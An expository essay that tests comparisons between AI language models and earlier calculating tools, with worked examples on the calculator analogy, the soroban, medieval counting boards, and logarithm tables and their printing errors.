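# Calculating Tools as Precedents for AI: The Abacus, Logarithm Tables, Calculators and Compilers

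## What the analogies claim and how to test them

A calculating tool does mental work that a person would otherwise do in their head or on paper. Familiar examples are the abacus, the logarithm table, the mechanical calculating machine and the pocket calculator. Programmers also have the compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people interested in how such programs will affect schools, jobs and skills have repeatedly compared them with these earlier tools, some to reassure and some to show that the comparison fits poorly.

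### Where the comparisons come from

The best-known use of the calculator comparison dates from January 2023, just after New York's public school system restricted access to ChatGPT. The journalist Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what he told educators. Altman replied that everyone would have to adapt to generated text, and that this was fine because people had adapted to calculators and "changed what we tested for in math classes I imagine". He called the new case "a more extreme version of that", with more extreme benefits. The quotations are from the machine transcript in hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023). The interview took place around 13 January, because StrictlyVC's own note, which appears under 18 January in Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023), dates it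 to "late last week". The headline of Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023) omits "I imagine" and so presents Altman's guess about the history of schooling as fact. Altman was still making the comparison in May 2024. In Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper* (2024), he mimics the people who supposedly thought mathematical education would be over once nobody had to work out a sine by hand.

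The programmer Simon Willison made a narrower comparison. Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, a post of 2 April, warned readers not to treat ChatGPT as a search engine. He said its strength was working on language that the user supplies, through tasks such as summarizing an essay, answering a question from given paragraphs, extracting facts, rewording text, suggesting titles, and finding a word that hints at something. He advised anyone who wanted it to work with particular facts to paste them in. A similar phrase was already in use in January, when Romero (2023), in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*, quoted a Stanford professor and a high-school teacher using it. Romero complained that people who used the analogy emphasized the flattering similarities and left out the rest.

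On 24 January 2023, three days before Romero's piece, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on Twitter that "The hottest new programming language is English". The post is recorded in ADS-L's *ADS Interesting AI Quotations (Part 2)*, a message to a mailing list on American usage. A post from 18 November 2022, which Karpathy later collected in *fave tweets wall*, had already described GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, as a general-purpose computer programmed with requests in natural language. In *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, Marcus wrote that Karpathy's sentence had reached almost four million people, but doubted that programming in English would work as well as people hoped.

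Karpathy's sentence does not mention compilers, but Haldar made the comparison in *LLMs are compilers*. A compiler turns C++ or Java into something close to machine instructions, and a language model turns English into C++ or Java. Programmers no longer read their compilers' output, and Haldar expected them to eventually stop reading language models' output too.

These claims are different, so evidence against one doesn't necessarily count against the others. Altman predicted that an institution would adjust, Willison gave advice about use, and Haldar forecast that a skill would stop mattering. Willison's post records Andy Baio's objection that a language model, unlike a calculator, can give different answers to the same input. This is a minor problem for Willison's advice and a serious one for Haldar's forecast, but it barely affects Altman's prediction, since schools can change their exams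 whether or not the tool's answers are consistent.

### What a language model is

A large language model, or language model for short, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or proofs in reply to a request. Verma (2023) explains how it works. The program turns the words of the request into numbers and uses them to compute a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "the four of us split the", for example, "bill" gets a high probability and "piano" a very low one. The program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. OpenAI also used people's judgments of the program's answers to shift the probabilities towards replies that read as more human.

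In early 2023 people mostly used AI for the tasks on Willison's list. By late 2026 they give it much larger ones, especially in programming. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates the change to November 2025. *November Inflection* (2026) is a programmer's account of giving up writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and leaving it to AI. In such work the model runs inside a "harness", a program that lets it open files, run commands and read the results. Karpathy's June 2026 list of things one can now simply ask for, reproduced in Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, includes explainers, dashboards, single-use apps and "giant research projects". Pupils also ask AI for essays, and mathematicians have begun to ask it for proofs.

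### How an argument from precedent works

All these comparisons share a standard form of argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out. A known case resembles a new case in certain respects and has some further feature, so the new case has that feature or a similar one, though this conclusion never follows with certainty.

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its light, crooked path, noise and passage through metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, but nobody knew whether it attracted lightning, so Franklin ended the passage, "Let the experiment be made." Relevant likenesses always give a good reason to test an analogy's conclusion, and sometimes they also make it probable. When Altman told Loizos that everyone would adapt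 and be better off, he was making the stronger claim, that the conclusion was probable, which needs much more support.

You can't test an analogy by adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences. The encyclopedia's counterexample compares swans with line segments. "Has the same color as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", but the fact that swans gather in flocks is no reason to think that congruent line segments do. The similarity must be relevant to the conclusion, and philosophers have found no formal rule for deciding whether it is.

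They do have a useful way of sorting the facts. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse put it to work on scientific models in the 1960s, with terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the properties two things share, the negative analogy of those they do not share, and the neutral analogy of those not yet known to be one or the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* illustrates this with a scale model of an airplane. The ratio of wing to tail is the same in the real one (positive) and the wood is not (negative). An engineer builds the model for the sake of the neutral part, to find out what is still unknown. With the calculator as the known case, the sorting looks something like this:

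| | Pocket calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Does in seconds what schools set as an exercise | Likewise |
| | Raised fears that pupils would lose basic skills | Likewise |
| Negative analogy | Same input, same answer | Replies to the same request vary |
| | Works on numbers and symbols under fixed rules | Takes any request in ordinary language |
| Neutral analogy | Pupils, on the whole, kept their arithmetic | Whether pupils will keep their writing and reasoning is not yet known |

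The calculator entry in the bottom row comes from the interpretation of fifty years of school studies in *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The main dispute is whether it also applies to AI. Hesse offered two conditions for judging such an inference. The inferred feature must be causally connected to the features the two cases share, and the known differences must not include anything essential to the result in the old case. The Stanford article rejects a third condition, that the similarities be observable, which would rule out every analogy in mathematics. Franklin knew of no mechanism and so could not have met the causal condition, but he still guessed correctly. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding which analogies to allow.

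For the calculator, they raise the question of why arithmetic survived. It may have survived because teachers rebuilt lessons and tests around the new device, in which case the same can happen again and Altman has a case. Or it may have survived because the calculator did only the sums and left pupils to work out which sums to do. That cause may be missing this time, because a language model can work that out too. Voinea and colleagues give weight to both explanations and conclude that the analogy is useful but insufficient.

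It is also unclear whether schools are adjusting as Altman expected. Menard's *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* cites a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American schoolteachers. In it, 78 percent wanted schools to teach responsible use of AI, but only a third said their own school had a formal policy on students' use of it. The poll also found that 54 percent thought AI makes it harder for students to develop critical thinking, though this is teachers' opinion and students' thinking was not measured.

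Another rule of thumb from the textbooks is that several analogies supporting the same conclusion make a stronger argument than one. This is a reason to consider the abacus, the logarithm table and the compiler as well as the calculator. But if the same feature made all these tools harmless, and language models lack it, then the four precedents together are little stronger than one.

### Three stages of a task

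Breaking a task into stages helps show whether the tools share such a feature. Voinea and colleagues divide work with a tool into three stages. In the input stage, someone frames the problem. In the transformation stage, someone or something carries out the operation. In the output stage, someone interprets and checks the result. Their example is splitting a restaurant bill, which is worth working through with numbers.

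Four friends have eaten food for 96 dollars and drunk wine for 36. One of them, Dana, had no wine. They want to leave a tip of 20 percent. At the input stage they decide that Dana should not pay for the wine, so that the food divides by four and the wine by three, and that the tip applies to both. The transformation is arithmetic:

- food, per person: 96 ÷ 4 × 1.2 = 28.80
- wine, per drinker: 36 ÷ 3 × 1.2 = 14.40

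At the output stage, they read these figures as debts. Dana owes 28.80 and each of the others owes 43.20. They can check that the four shares add up to 158.40, which is the bill of 132 plus 20%.

A calculator does only the middle part. Someone has to notice that Dana skipped the wine and that the problem calls for division. A diner could always leave those decisions to a friend, but not to the calculator. If the user keys in 1.02 instead of 1.2, the calculator multiplies correctly and gives shares of 24.48 and 36.72, which look reasonable. A person can catch the slip by adding up the shares and noticing that the total, 134.64, exceeds 132 by much less than a fifth.

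With a language model, one of the friends can photograph the receipt and write "split this fairly, Dana didn't drink". The model does all three stages and returns a message ready to send to the group, with the shares, the tip and a line of explanation. If the restaurant had already added a service charge and the model added a tip on top of it, the arithmetic would still be right and the shares would still add up to the total. The friends could find the mistake only by checking the receipt, which they no longer need to read to split the bill.

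Delegation means handing a step of mental work to a tool or another person, and how much is delegated depends partly on the user. The four friends could have settled the shares themselves and asked the model only for the sums. Willison's advice to paste in one's own facts similarly has the user supply part of the input. "Calculator for words" fits this use best, but still imperfectly. Willison had found Bing and Bard, two early chatbots with search engines attached, adding invented details to answers that should have come entirely from the pages they had retrieved.

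### Five questions for every tool

The restaurant bill example raises most of the questions one would ask about a tool that takes over mental work. The same five questions apply to every such tool, from the abacus to the language model.

1. Which stage does it take over? A precedent in which the tool did only the transformation is weak evidence about a tool that can do all three.
2. How do people find its errors? They may repeat the sum, estimate the answer, compare two copies of a table or test a program. What matters is whether checking costs less than doing the work over again, and whether a wrong answer looks wrong.
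3. What must the user still know? For the calculator at the restaurant it was when to divide, and about how large a fifth of the bill should be.
4. What practice disappears along with the manual work? People who do sums by hand get better at sums, and perhaps at other things that nobody set out to teach them. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, in a person or a whole occupation, because a tool now does the work that trained it. The loss may be trivial. Hardly anyone misses the ability to extract a square root on paper.
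5. Who gains work and who loses it? School studies are no help with this one, since nobody pays pupils for their sums. The evidence has to come from the offices, observatories and programming departments where people once did the work for a wage.

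## The abacus and written arithmetic

An abacus stores a number while the person moving the beads does the calculating. It takes over only one part of the transformation stage, remembering the running total, which someone doing sums in their head would have to do themselves. Over several centuries, Europeans replaced the abacus with written arithmetic, which required them to memorize more.

### Adding on a soroban

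The modern Japanese abacus, the soroban, is a frame of rods crossed by a horizontal beam. Each rod represents one digit and has one bead above the beam, worth 5, and four below, worth 1 each. A bead counts only when pushed toward the beam. To show 7, the user pushes the upper bead down and two lower beads up on the ones rod. The next rod to the left represents tens, the next hundreds, and so on.

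Often a rod has too few free beads to add a digit directly. Adding 3 to a rod that shows 2 takes three lower beads, and only two are left. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) explains that the user handles this by learning which digits pair up to make 5 and which make 10. Since 3 is 5 less 2, the user pushes the 5-bead down and takes away two 1-beads. If the total on a rod would pass 9, the user subtracts the added digit's partner in 10 and carries by pushing up one bead on the rod to the left. There are two pairs for 5 (4 and 1, 3 and 2) and five for 10 (9 and 1, 8 and 2, 7 and 3, 6 and 4, 5 and 5).

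To work out 278 + 346, the user sets 278 and then adds the second number from the left:

| Add | Rule | Moves | Soroban shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | Set the first number | 278 |
| 300 | 3 = 5 − 2 | Hundreds rod: 5-bead down, two 1-beads down | 578 |
| 40 | 4 = 10 − 6 | Tens rod: one 1-bead down, 5-bead up. Hundreds rod: one 1-bead up | 618 |
| 6 | 6 = 10 − 4 | Units rod: one 1-bead up, 5-bead up. Tens rod: one 1-bead up | 624 |

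The last row uses both kinds of pair. The user has to take 4 from a units rod that shows 8. Only three 1-beads are against the beam, so the user removes 5 and adds back 1.

The user never needs to know that 8 and 6 make 14. Kojima warns learners not to think about the sum. When adding 3 to 4, they should recall that 2 is the partner of 3, move the beads, and let the answer form on the board, without thinking of 7.

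On the soroban, each line of the table replaces the one before. At the end it shows only 624, and both 278 and 346 are gone. Kojima admits this is a disadvantage, since a user who makes a mistake must redo the whole calculation.

### The same sum with counters and with a pen

The abacus of medieval Europe was a table or cloth marked with lines, on which a clerk laid loose counters. *The Introduction of "Arabic" Numerals in European Accounting* (Durham, 1992) argues that Roman numerals made good sense to use with it. In one common layout, the lines stood for I, X, C and M and the spaces between them for V, L and D, so a Roman numeral described the counters on the table.

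To add CCLXXVIII (278) and CCCXXXXVI (346) on such a table, a clerk only has to count to five and know when to trade counters. The clerk lays out both numbers and pushes the counters together, which gives five Cs, one L, six Xs, two Vs and four Is. The clerk then trades five Xs for an L, two Ls for a C, two Vs for an X and five Cs for a D, which leaves DCXXIIII, or 624. The number of counters in a trade could also change to suit the money, with 12 pence to a shilling and 20 shillings to a pound.

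Written arithmetic uses the Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9, which came to Europe from India through the Arab world. To add 278 and 346, a person starts at the right. 8 and 6 make 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. Then 7, 4 and the carried 1 make 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. 2, 3 and the carried 1 make 6, which gives 624. The person must already know sums such as 8 + 6 = 14. There are 45 of these for the digits 1 to 9, and 45 corresponding products for multiplication.

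In return, the paper still shows both numbers and the answer. If the writer forgets the second carry and gets 524, someone else can go down the columns and find the mistake in the hundreds. One advantage of the new numerals, according to Danna's *Figuring Out* (2021), is that a person can check a calculation without repeating all of it.

### From the counting board to the pen

In 1202 Leonardo of Pisa, now known as Fibonacci, completed the *Liber Abaci*, a Latin survey of Hindu-Arabic mathematics with many commercial problems. Scholars had known the digits since at least the eleventh century and used them for astronomy and the calendar. Merchants learned them from the late thirteenth century in Italian "abbacus schools", which, despite the name, taught written methods rather than the counting board. Pupils were usually 11 to 13 years old. Danna counts more than 70 masters in over 20 such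 schools in Florence alone. The new method thus created an occupation, whose members taught, wrote manuals and advised merchant-bankers.

A problem from a Florentine manual of about 1339 shows the kind of calculation merchants needed. A mark of silver, which is 8 ounces, costs 75 soldi in Avignon. The same silver weighs 8¼ ounces by the weights of Genoa, and the merchant needs to know the price per mark at which he can sell it there without loss. The solution is to multiply 8 by 75 and divide the resulting 600 by 8¼, which gives 72 soldi and 8 8/11 denari. This is hard to do with counters, and Danna thinks that fractions and exchange rates are the reason Tuscan bankers switched to written arithmetic.

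Durham disagrees, and finds no medieval merchant complaining about Roman numerals or the speed of the counting board. He gives more weight to changes in education, helped by cheaper paper. The two historians disagree partly because they use different evidence. Danna's main source is a catalogue of 1,280 arithmetic manuals, which show how people learned to calculate, while Durham studies account books, which record only results. A merchant could work a sum in one notation and enter the result in the other, and Danna cites Italian accounts in which this seems to have happened.

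Account books were slow to adopt Hindu-Arabic numerals. Durham finds a few amounts written in them in 1305, but the Medici bank did not use them in its amount columns until 1439, and they became standard in Europe only in the late sixteenth century. According to Danna, they reached the books of Augsburg in the late fifteenth century and those of Antwerp in the mid-sixteenth. In England they started to appear in private accounts between the 1590s and the mid-seventeenth century, and in public accounts later.

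The best-known sign of resistance is a rule that the Florentine guild of money changers adopted in 1299. The text, which Durham prints, forbids members to write anything in their account books in the manner "of the abacus" and tells them to write "openly and fully" in letters. *The Algorists vs. the Abacists* repeats the usual interpretation, that the rule forbade the city's bankers to use Arabic numerals. The wording is less clear than that, and Durham suspects that the target may have been rows of dots copied from the counting board, which would have been easy to alter. The rule gives no reason. Whipple Museum's *A Brief History of Calculating Devices* gives the usual reason for such hesitation, a concern about accuracy and forgery, and Durham also thinks fraud was the worry, because the neighboring articles deal with usury and notaries. On either reading, the rule restricted how members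 kept their records but not how they calculated.

For most of this period people used both methods. Danna thinks Italian merchants switched between them as convenient. The most successful German arithmetic book, which Adam Ries published in 1522, taught reckoning "on the lines" and with the pen, and it had gone through 113 editions by 1656. An English primer of 1536 or 1537 promised both skills in its title. In John Palsgrave's French textbook of 1530, a speaker boasts of reckoning a sum six times by pen before someone else could do it once with counters. Durham considers this remark slanted, and notes that ten years later Palsgrave still wrote as if counters were the normal way to find a total.

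*Foundations as Superstructure* (Manin, 2012) describes a woodcut from the 1504 Strasbourg edition of Gregor Reisch's encyclopedia *Margarita Philosophica*. A woman who represents Arithmetic stands over two men at separate tables, one bent over a counting board and the other writing digits. In Manin's reading, contemporaries saw in the picture a new age of democratic learning, but Arithmetic blesses both men. Later writers often present it as a contest, but the dates fit Manin's reading better than a quick victory for written arithmetic, since the two methods coexisted for more than three hundred years, from the first Tuscan bankers to the English clerks of the seventeenth century. Elsewhere the bead abacus lasted far longer. Manin, who was born in 1937, remembered every shop cashier in Russia using one.

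### Does the abacus weaken number sense?

Knott wrote in 1885 that foreigners in Japan looked down on shopkeepers who used a soroban for sums that a Westerner would do mentally. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the complaint its best-known form in a story about a contest with an abacus user in Brazil. Feynman lost at addition but won at cube roots, where the number happened to be 1729.03. He knew that a cubic foot contains 1,728 cubic inches, so the cube root of 1728 is 12. The remaining 1.03, divided by 3 × 12², adds about 0.0024, which gives 12.0024. *The Prehistory of Computing I* quotes Feynman's conclusion that "we're slower at basic arithmetic, but we know numbers." An abacus user, he said, has to memorize which beads to push, but not that 9 and 7 make 16.

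*The Prehistory of Computing I* calls this conclusion backwards, because an operator who gets the right answer without thinking about the numbers is following an algorithm, and computation consists of procedures that need no thought. That is a good defense of the abacus as a way of computing, but it does not answer Feynman, who was talking about what the user learns. Kojima, a soroban enthusiast, agrees with Feynman about the facts and recommends the method because it saves mental effort.

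The story is weak because written arithmetic had little to do with Feynman's win either. People don't learn that 12 cubed is 1728 by adding columns of figures, and written long division is about as mechanical as using an abacus. The story compares an exceptional physicist with a stranger, on a number that happened to suit the physicist.

A more famous contest is no better as a test of number sense, but it shows how fast a trained user could be. In November 1946 the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* matched Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion soroban operator from Japan's postal savings bureau, against Private Thomas Wood, the Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. Matsuzaki won four of the five events and lost only at multiplication. In the first heat, they added fifty numbers of three to six digits, which took Matsuzaki 1 minute 14.8 seconds and Wood 2 minutes 0.2 seconds.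 Kojima's table gives each man 40 correct answers out of 45 over the three heats each of subtraction, multiplication and division, so the soroban's advantage was speed rather than accuracy. The table came from Matsuzaki and has at least one odd entry, which gives Wood a multiplication heat even though he was slower and had the same number of correct answers.

Such speed took a lot of practice. Kojima's figures imply that a first-grade licence took about two years of practice at an hour a day, and people who started after their teens never got one. The calculator also drew ahead as the numbers grew longer. Toshio Kashio, one of the brothers who founded the calculator maker Casio, read about the contest in a newspaper and, according to Literary Hub's *How Complex Math and Human Innovation Created the Calculator*, found the losing machine more interesting. Japanese schools cut back soroban lessons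 sharply in the late 1970s. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, two hours a year remain in the third and fourth grades.

Soroban users can learn to calculate without the tool, which counts against the idea that it leaves them helpless. After enough practice, they can put it away and move the beads of an imagined one, a technique called mental abacus. Kojima reports that in 1952 a master added ten ten-digit numbers this way in 13.6 seconds. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, a study of children in India, found that users picture the abacus column by column and that verbal interference disrupts their calculations very little.

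In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary pupils benefit from abacus training. Their experiment ran for three years at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. They randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, to two groups. Both groups took the school's normal mathematics lessons and had three extra hours a week. One group spent these hours on the abacus, first physical and then mental, and the other spent them on a standard mathematics course.

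After three years the abacus group was ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test, with an effect size of 0.60 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89). An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and 0.60 is large for a teaching method. On a standard calculation test the effect size was 0.24. The researchers found no harm on the tests closest to number sense. In a test of place value, children filled in gaps such as 436 = 6 + ___ + 30. The abacus group did better, with an effect size of 0.28, but this advantage did not hold up when the researchers modeled each child's progress over time. When children picked the larger of two sets of dots, the groups did not reliably differ.

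The abacus group happened to be better at arithmetic when the trial began. The analysis adjusted for this, but Barner and colleagues want a replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect. The gains went mainly to children who started with better spatial memory, and the rest did about as well as the control group. *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) describes a shorter trial in an American school, which found no significant advantage in computation after one year. The children in the Indian trial all learned written arithmetic too, so its results may not apply to someone who learns only the beads, which is the person Feynman had in mind. The Indian trial does make it unlikely that abacus lessons damage the number sense of children who also learn to calculate on paper.

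### More to memorize

A medieval clerk needed to know two trading rules to add with counters. A soroban user needs seven pairs of digits, and someone with a pen needs 45 sums. The difference is smaller for multiplication, because soroban users also need the multiplication table, and Durham thinks medieval clerks probably looked up their products in written tables. Written arithmetic also required people to read and write, and Danna points out that this was a lot to expect of a medieval tradesman. But it was easier on the fingers, and nobody needed two years of daily practice to add at a useful speed with a pen.

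A new method can therefore give its users more to learn. Written arithmetic required them to memorize more, which they accepted for the sake of fractions and a record that others could check. It is a limited precedent for AI because pen and paper do none of the steps for the user. People who switched to written arithmetic had to learn it first, and they kept practicing arithmetic every time they used it. English universities did not teach practical arithmetic, so the diarist Samuel Pepys took private lessons in the basics after he became Clerk of the Acts to the Navy Board.

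## Logarithm tables and the slide rule

Multiplying two seven-digit numbers with pen and paper takes 49 single-digit multiplications, and then adding up seven rows. Astronomers did this kind of calculation constantly. From 1614, they could buy a logarithm table that let them replace the multiplication with an addition.

### Multiplying by adding

The decimal logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it. Since 100 is 10², its logarithm is 2. The logarithm of 3.456 is about 0.5386, because 10 to the power 0.5386 is about 3.456. If a = 10ᵐ and b = 10ⁿ, then ab = 10ᵐ × 10ⁿ = 10ᵐ⁺ⁿ, and so

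log(ab) = log a + log b.

For the same reason, division becomes subtraction, and taking a square root becomes halving. To multiply 3.456 by 7.89 with a four-figure table, a user needs these entries:

| Number | Logarithm |
|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.4346 |
| 2.73 | 0.4362 |
| 3.45 | 0.5378 |
| 3.46 | 0.5391 |
| 7.89 | 0.8971 |

1. The table has no entry for 3.456, which lies six tenths of the way from 3.45 to 3.46. The two logarithms differ by 0.0013, and six tenths of that is about 0.0008, so the user takes 0.5386. This is linear interpolation.
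2. Adding the logarithm of 7.89 gives 0.5386 + 0.8971 = 1.4357.
3. The 1 before the decimal point means that the answer lies between 10 and 100. The rest, 0.4357, is 11/16 of the way from 0.4346 to 0.4362, which corresponds to 2.727. The answer is 27.27.

The exact product is 27.26784. To six places the logarithms are 0.538574 and 0.897077. The four-figure table rounds both up, making their sum too large by about 0.00005, which alone would make the product too large by 0.003. The reverse lookup also uses rounded entries, which happen to cancel part of the error, and gives 27.269 before the final rounding. In less lucky cases the fourth figure is off by one or two, and calculations that needed more figures required a larger table.

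### Napier, Briggs and Vlacq

The Scottish nobleman John Napier published the first table of logarithms in 1614, but his logarithms differed from the ones used above. He defined them using two moving points, as Roegel (2012) explains in *Napier's ideal construction of the logarithms*. The points start at the same time and at the same speed. The first keeps that speed, while the second travels along a line 10,000,000 units long and slows down so that its speed is always proportional to the distance it has left. When the second point has a distance x left, the distance covered by the first is Napier's logarithm of x. In modern notation this is 10⁷ × ln(10⁷/x), where ln is the natural logarithm.

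Napier's logarithm of 10,000,000 is therefore 0, and the logarithms grow as the numbers shrink. They differ in direction and scale from natural logarithms, although Manin calls them that. Napier wanted to simplify trigonometry, and he chose 10,000,000 because a sine was then a length in a circle of some large radius. His table gives the logarithm of the sine of every angle in steps of one minute, a sixtieth of a degree.

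Plain multiplication with these logarithms is awkward, because the user has to subtract the logarithm of 1, about 161 million, from every sum. The constant cancels in an expression like ab/c, the kind that comes up in solving triangles. One of Napier's examples has sides of 57,955 and 26,302, with an angle of 26° opposite the shorter one. The sine of the angle opposite the longer side is sin 26° × 57,955 / 26,302. With the table, this takes one addition and one subtraction and gives an angle of 75°. Napier adds that the angle would be 105° if it looked obtuse, since both angles have the same sine and the user had to look at the triangle to choose between them.

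The tables took Napier 20 years. Early on he made an error in a sequence of 50 repeated multiplications, ending at 9995001.2229 instead of 9995001.2248, and built the later steps on the result. His logarithm for the sine of 30° was 6,931,469 but should have been 6,931,472. Roegel takes the error as a sign that Napier did all the computing alone. Napier left improvements to "the learned, who perchance may have plenty of pupils and computers", where "computers" meant people who calculated. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2025) quotes the line in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*.

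Henry Briggs, professor of geometry at Gresham College in London, visited Napier in the summers of 1615 and 1616, and they agreed to change the system. An appendix to Napier's *Mirifici Logarithmorum Canonis Constructio*, published in 1619 after his death, proposes a better kind of logarithm in which the logarithm of 1 is 0. Briggs also made the logarithm of 10 equal to 1. Moving a number's decimal point then changes only the whole-number part of its logarithm. The logarithm of 3.456 is 0.5386 and that of 345.6 is 2.5386, so one table entry serves both.

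*A reconstruction of the tables of Briggs' Arithmetica logarithmica (1624)* (Roegel, 2011) describes how Briggs computed his logarithms. The square root of 10 has the logarithm 0.5, the square root of that has 0.25, and so on. Briggs took 54 successive square roots, which brought him extremely close to 1. He found that the logarithm of a number this close to 1 is about 0.4343 times the difference between the number and 1. To get the logarithm of 2, he divided 2¹⁰ = 1024 by 1000 and took 47 successive square roots of the result, 1.024. He found the logarithm of the last root and doubled it 47 times, which gave 0.0103 for the logarithm of 1.024. Adding 3, the logarithm of 1000, gave 3.0103 for 1024, and dividing by 10 gave 0.30103 for 2, though Briggs carried far more digits. Composite numbers needed only addition, since the logarithm of 6 is that of 2 plus that of 3.

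Briggs's *Arithmetica logarithmica* of 1624 gave logarithms to 14 decimal places for the numbers from 1 to 20,000 and from 90,001 to 100,000. Briggs had help. According to one later account, he employed eight human computers for a year, though Roegel notes that this does not quite fit the dates. He had made good progress on the missing logarithms when the Dutchman Adriaan Vlacq published all 100,000 to ten places in 1628. Briggs wrote that he was "eased of that charge and care", but complained that Vlacq had cut four figures from every entry and left out two chapters. Nobody printed a complete table with at least Briggs's precision until 1952.

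Ten decimal places were enough for most people, and Vlacq's table became the basis of almost all later ones. Logarithms had already spread quickly among astronomers and navigators. The cartographer Edward Wright translated Napier's book into English within two years, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler published his own logarithm tables. Logarithms reached China in 1653, and *A reconstruction of the tables* traces the tables in the *Shuli Jingyun*, a Chinese mathematical collection of 1723, directly to Vlacq. Navigators at sea could find their longitude by measuring the angle between the moon and a star, and the calculation needed several tables.

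Writers often credit the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace with the compliment that logarithms doubled astronomers' lives by shortening their work. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers by long multiplication required 49 single-digit products. With logarithm tables, it took two lookups, one addition and a reverse lookup.

### What users no longer did, and what they had to learn

With logarithm tables, people who calculated for a living no longer had to do long multiplication or division in their daily work. They still had to add and subtract accurately, and they needed three skills that long multiplication does not require.

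The user of a logarithm table has to interpolate between entries, both when looking up a logarithm and when converting one back to a number, and has to keep track of the decimal point. The table prints only the digits after the point in each logarithm, since these are the same for 3.456 and 345.6, and the user supplies the whole number in front. For 0.03456 the whole number is −2, and the user has to remember that the 0.5386 after it is still positive. Getting the whole number wrong by one makes the answer ten times too small or too large, such as 2.727 or 272.7 instead of 27.27.

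Users also had to put the problem into a suitable form, a skill that long multiplication didn't require. Logarithms turn products into sums but don't simplify sums, because log(a + b) has no simple expression in terms of log a and log b. Suppose that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is 7.89 and another side is 3.456. The third side is √(7.89² − 3.456²). The user could look up each square, subtract one from the other, and then use logarithms again to find the root. It's easier to rewrite the difference of squares as a product, (7.89 − 3.456) × (7.89 + 3.456), or 4.434 × 11.346. The user then adds the logarithms of these two numbers, halves the sum and looks up the number with that logarithm, 7.093.

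A logarithm table took over most of the transformation stage but made the input stage slightly harder, because people framing a problem now also had to choose a version of the formula that they could calculate with the table.

### Errors in the tables

Suppose a printer swaps two digits and gives the logarithm of 3.45 as 0.5387 instead of 0.5378. Someone who uses it to multiply 3.45 by 7.89 gets about 27.28, when the right answer is 27.22. Neither 0.5387 nor 27.28 looks wrong. The user could find the mistake only by doing the long multiplication that the table was meant to replace.

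A user could detect the misprint by checking the differences between neighboring entries. From 3.43 to 3.47, the correct logarithms rise by 13, 12, 13 and 12 units in the last place. With the misprint, they rise by 13, 21, 4 and 12. This check could catch a large error but not a small one, because rounding already makes the steps uneven.

Edward Sang of Edinburgh found many of these small errors by computing a large table of logarithms from scratch. In *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874), he compared his results with Vlacq's entries for 20,000 to 30,000 and found 42 errors that had gone unnoticed for two and a half centuries. Forty were in the last place, and the other two were misprints, which Sang could identify because the differences beside them were right. Six of the 42 were in the logarithms of numbers ending in 0, so anyone could have found them by comparing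 entries within Vlacq's book. For example, the logarithms of 2,220 and 22,200 should have the same decimals, but Vlacq's ended in 45 for the first and 44 for the second.

A wrong digit in the tenth place changes a product by about two parts in ten billion, too little to endanger a ship. Other tables had worse errors. *The calculating engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review*, describes many of them. Project Gutenberg catalogues it under the name of the mathematician Charles Babbage, but it is an admiring review of Babbage's plan for a machine to compute and print tables, so its author had a motive to make existing tables look bad. The reviewer took forty tables at random from a private library and counted more than 3,700 errors acknowledged in their published corrections. One person had found over a thousand errors in the first edition of a set of tables that the British government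 published for navigators.

Errors got in at every step:

- **Computing.** A comparison with an independent French manuscript turned up 19 errors in Michael Taylor's logarithms of 1792. According to the *Edinburgh Review* article, 18 of them came from carrying a 1 when there was nothing to carry, or forgetting to. One forgotten carry also spoiled the next five entries, because each was computed from the one before.
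- **Printing.** In Vlacq's table, the reviewer inferred, the inking pads pulled out a loose 4 and a loose 8, and the pressman put them back in each other's places. At least sixteen later tables kept only seven decimals and so dropped the swapped digits, but they had rounded from them, which made the seventh decimal wrong.
- **Copying.** That swap was one of six errors from Vlacq that turned up in thirteen tables published in London between 1633 and 1822. They were also in tables from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese set that named no source.

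The corrections also contained errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed the 19 corrections to Taylor's tables. The next year's edition corrected that list but gave a wrong angle, so the reviewer called for an "erratum of the erratum of the errata".

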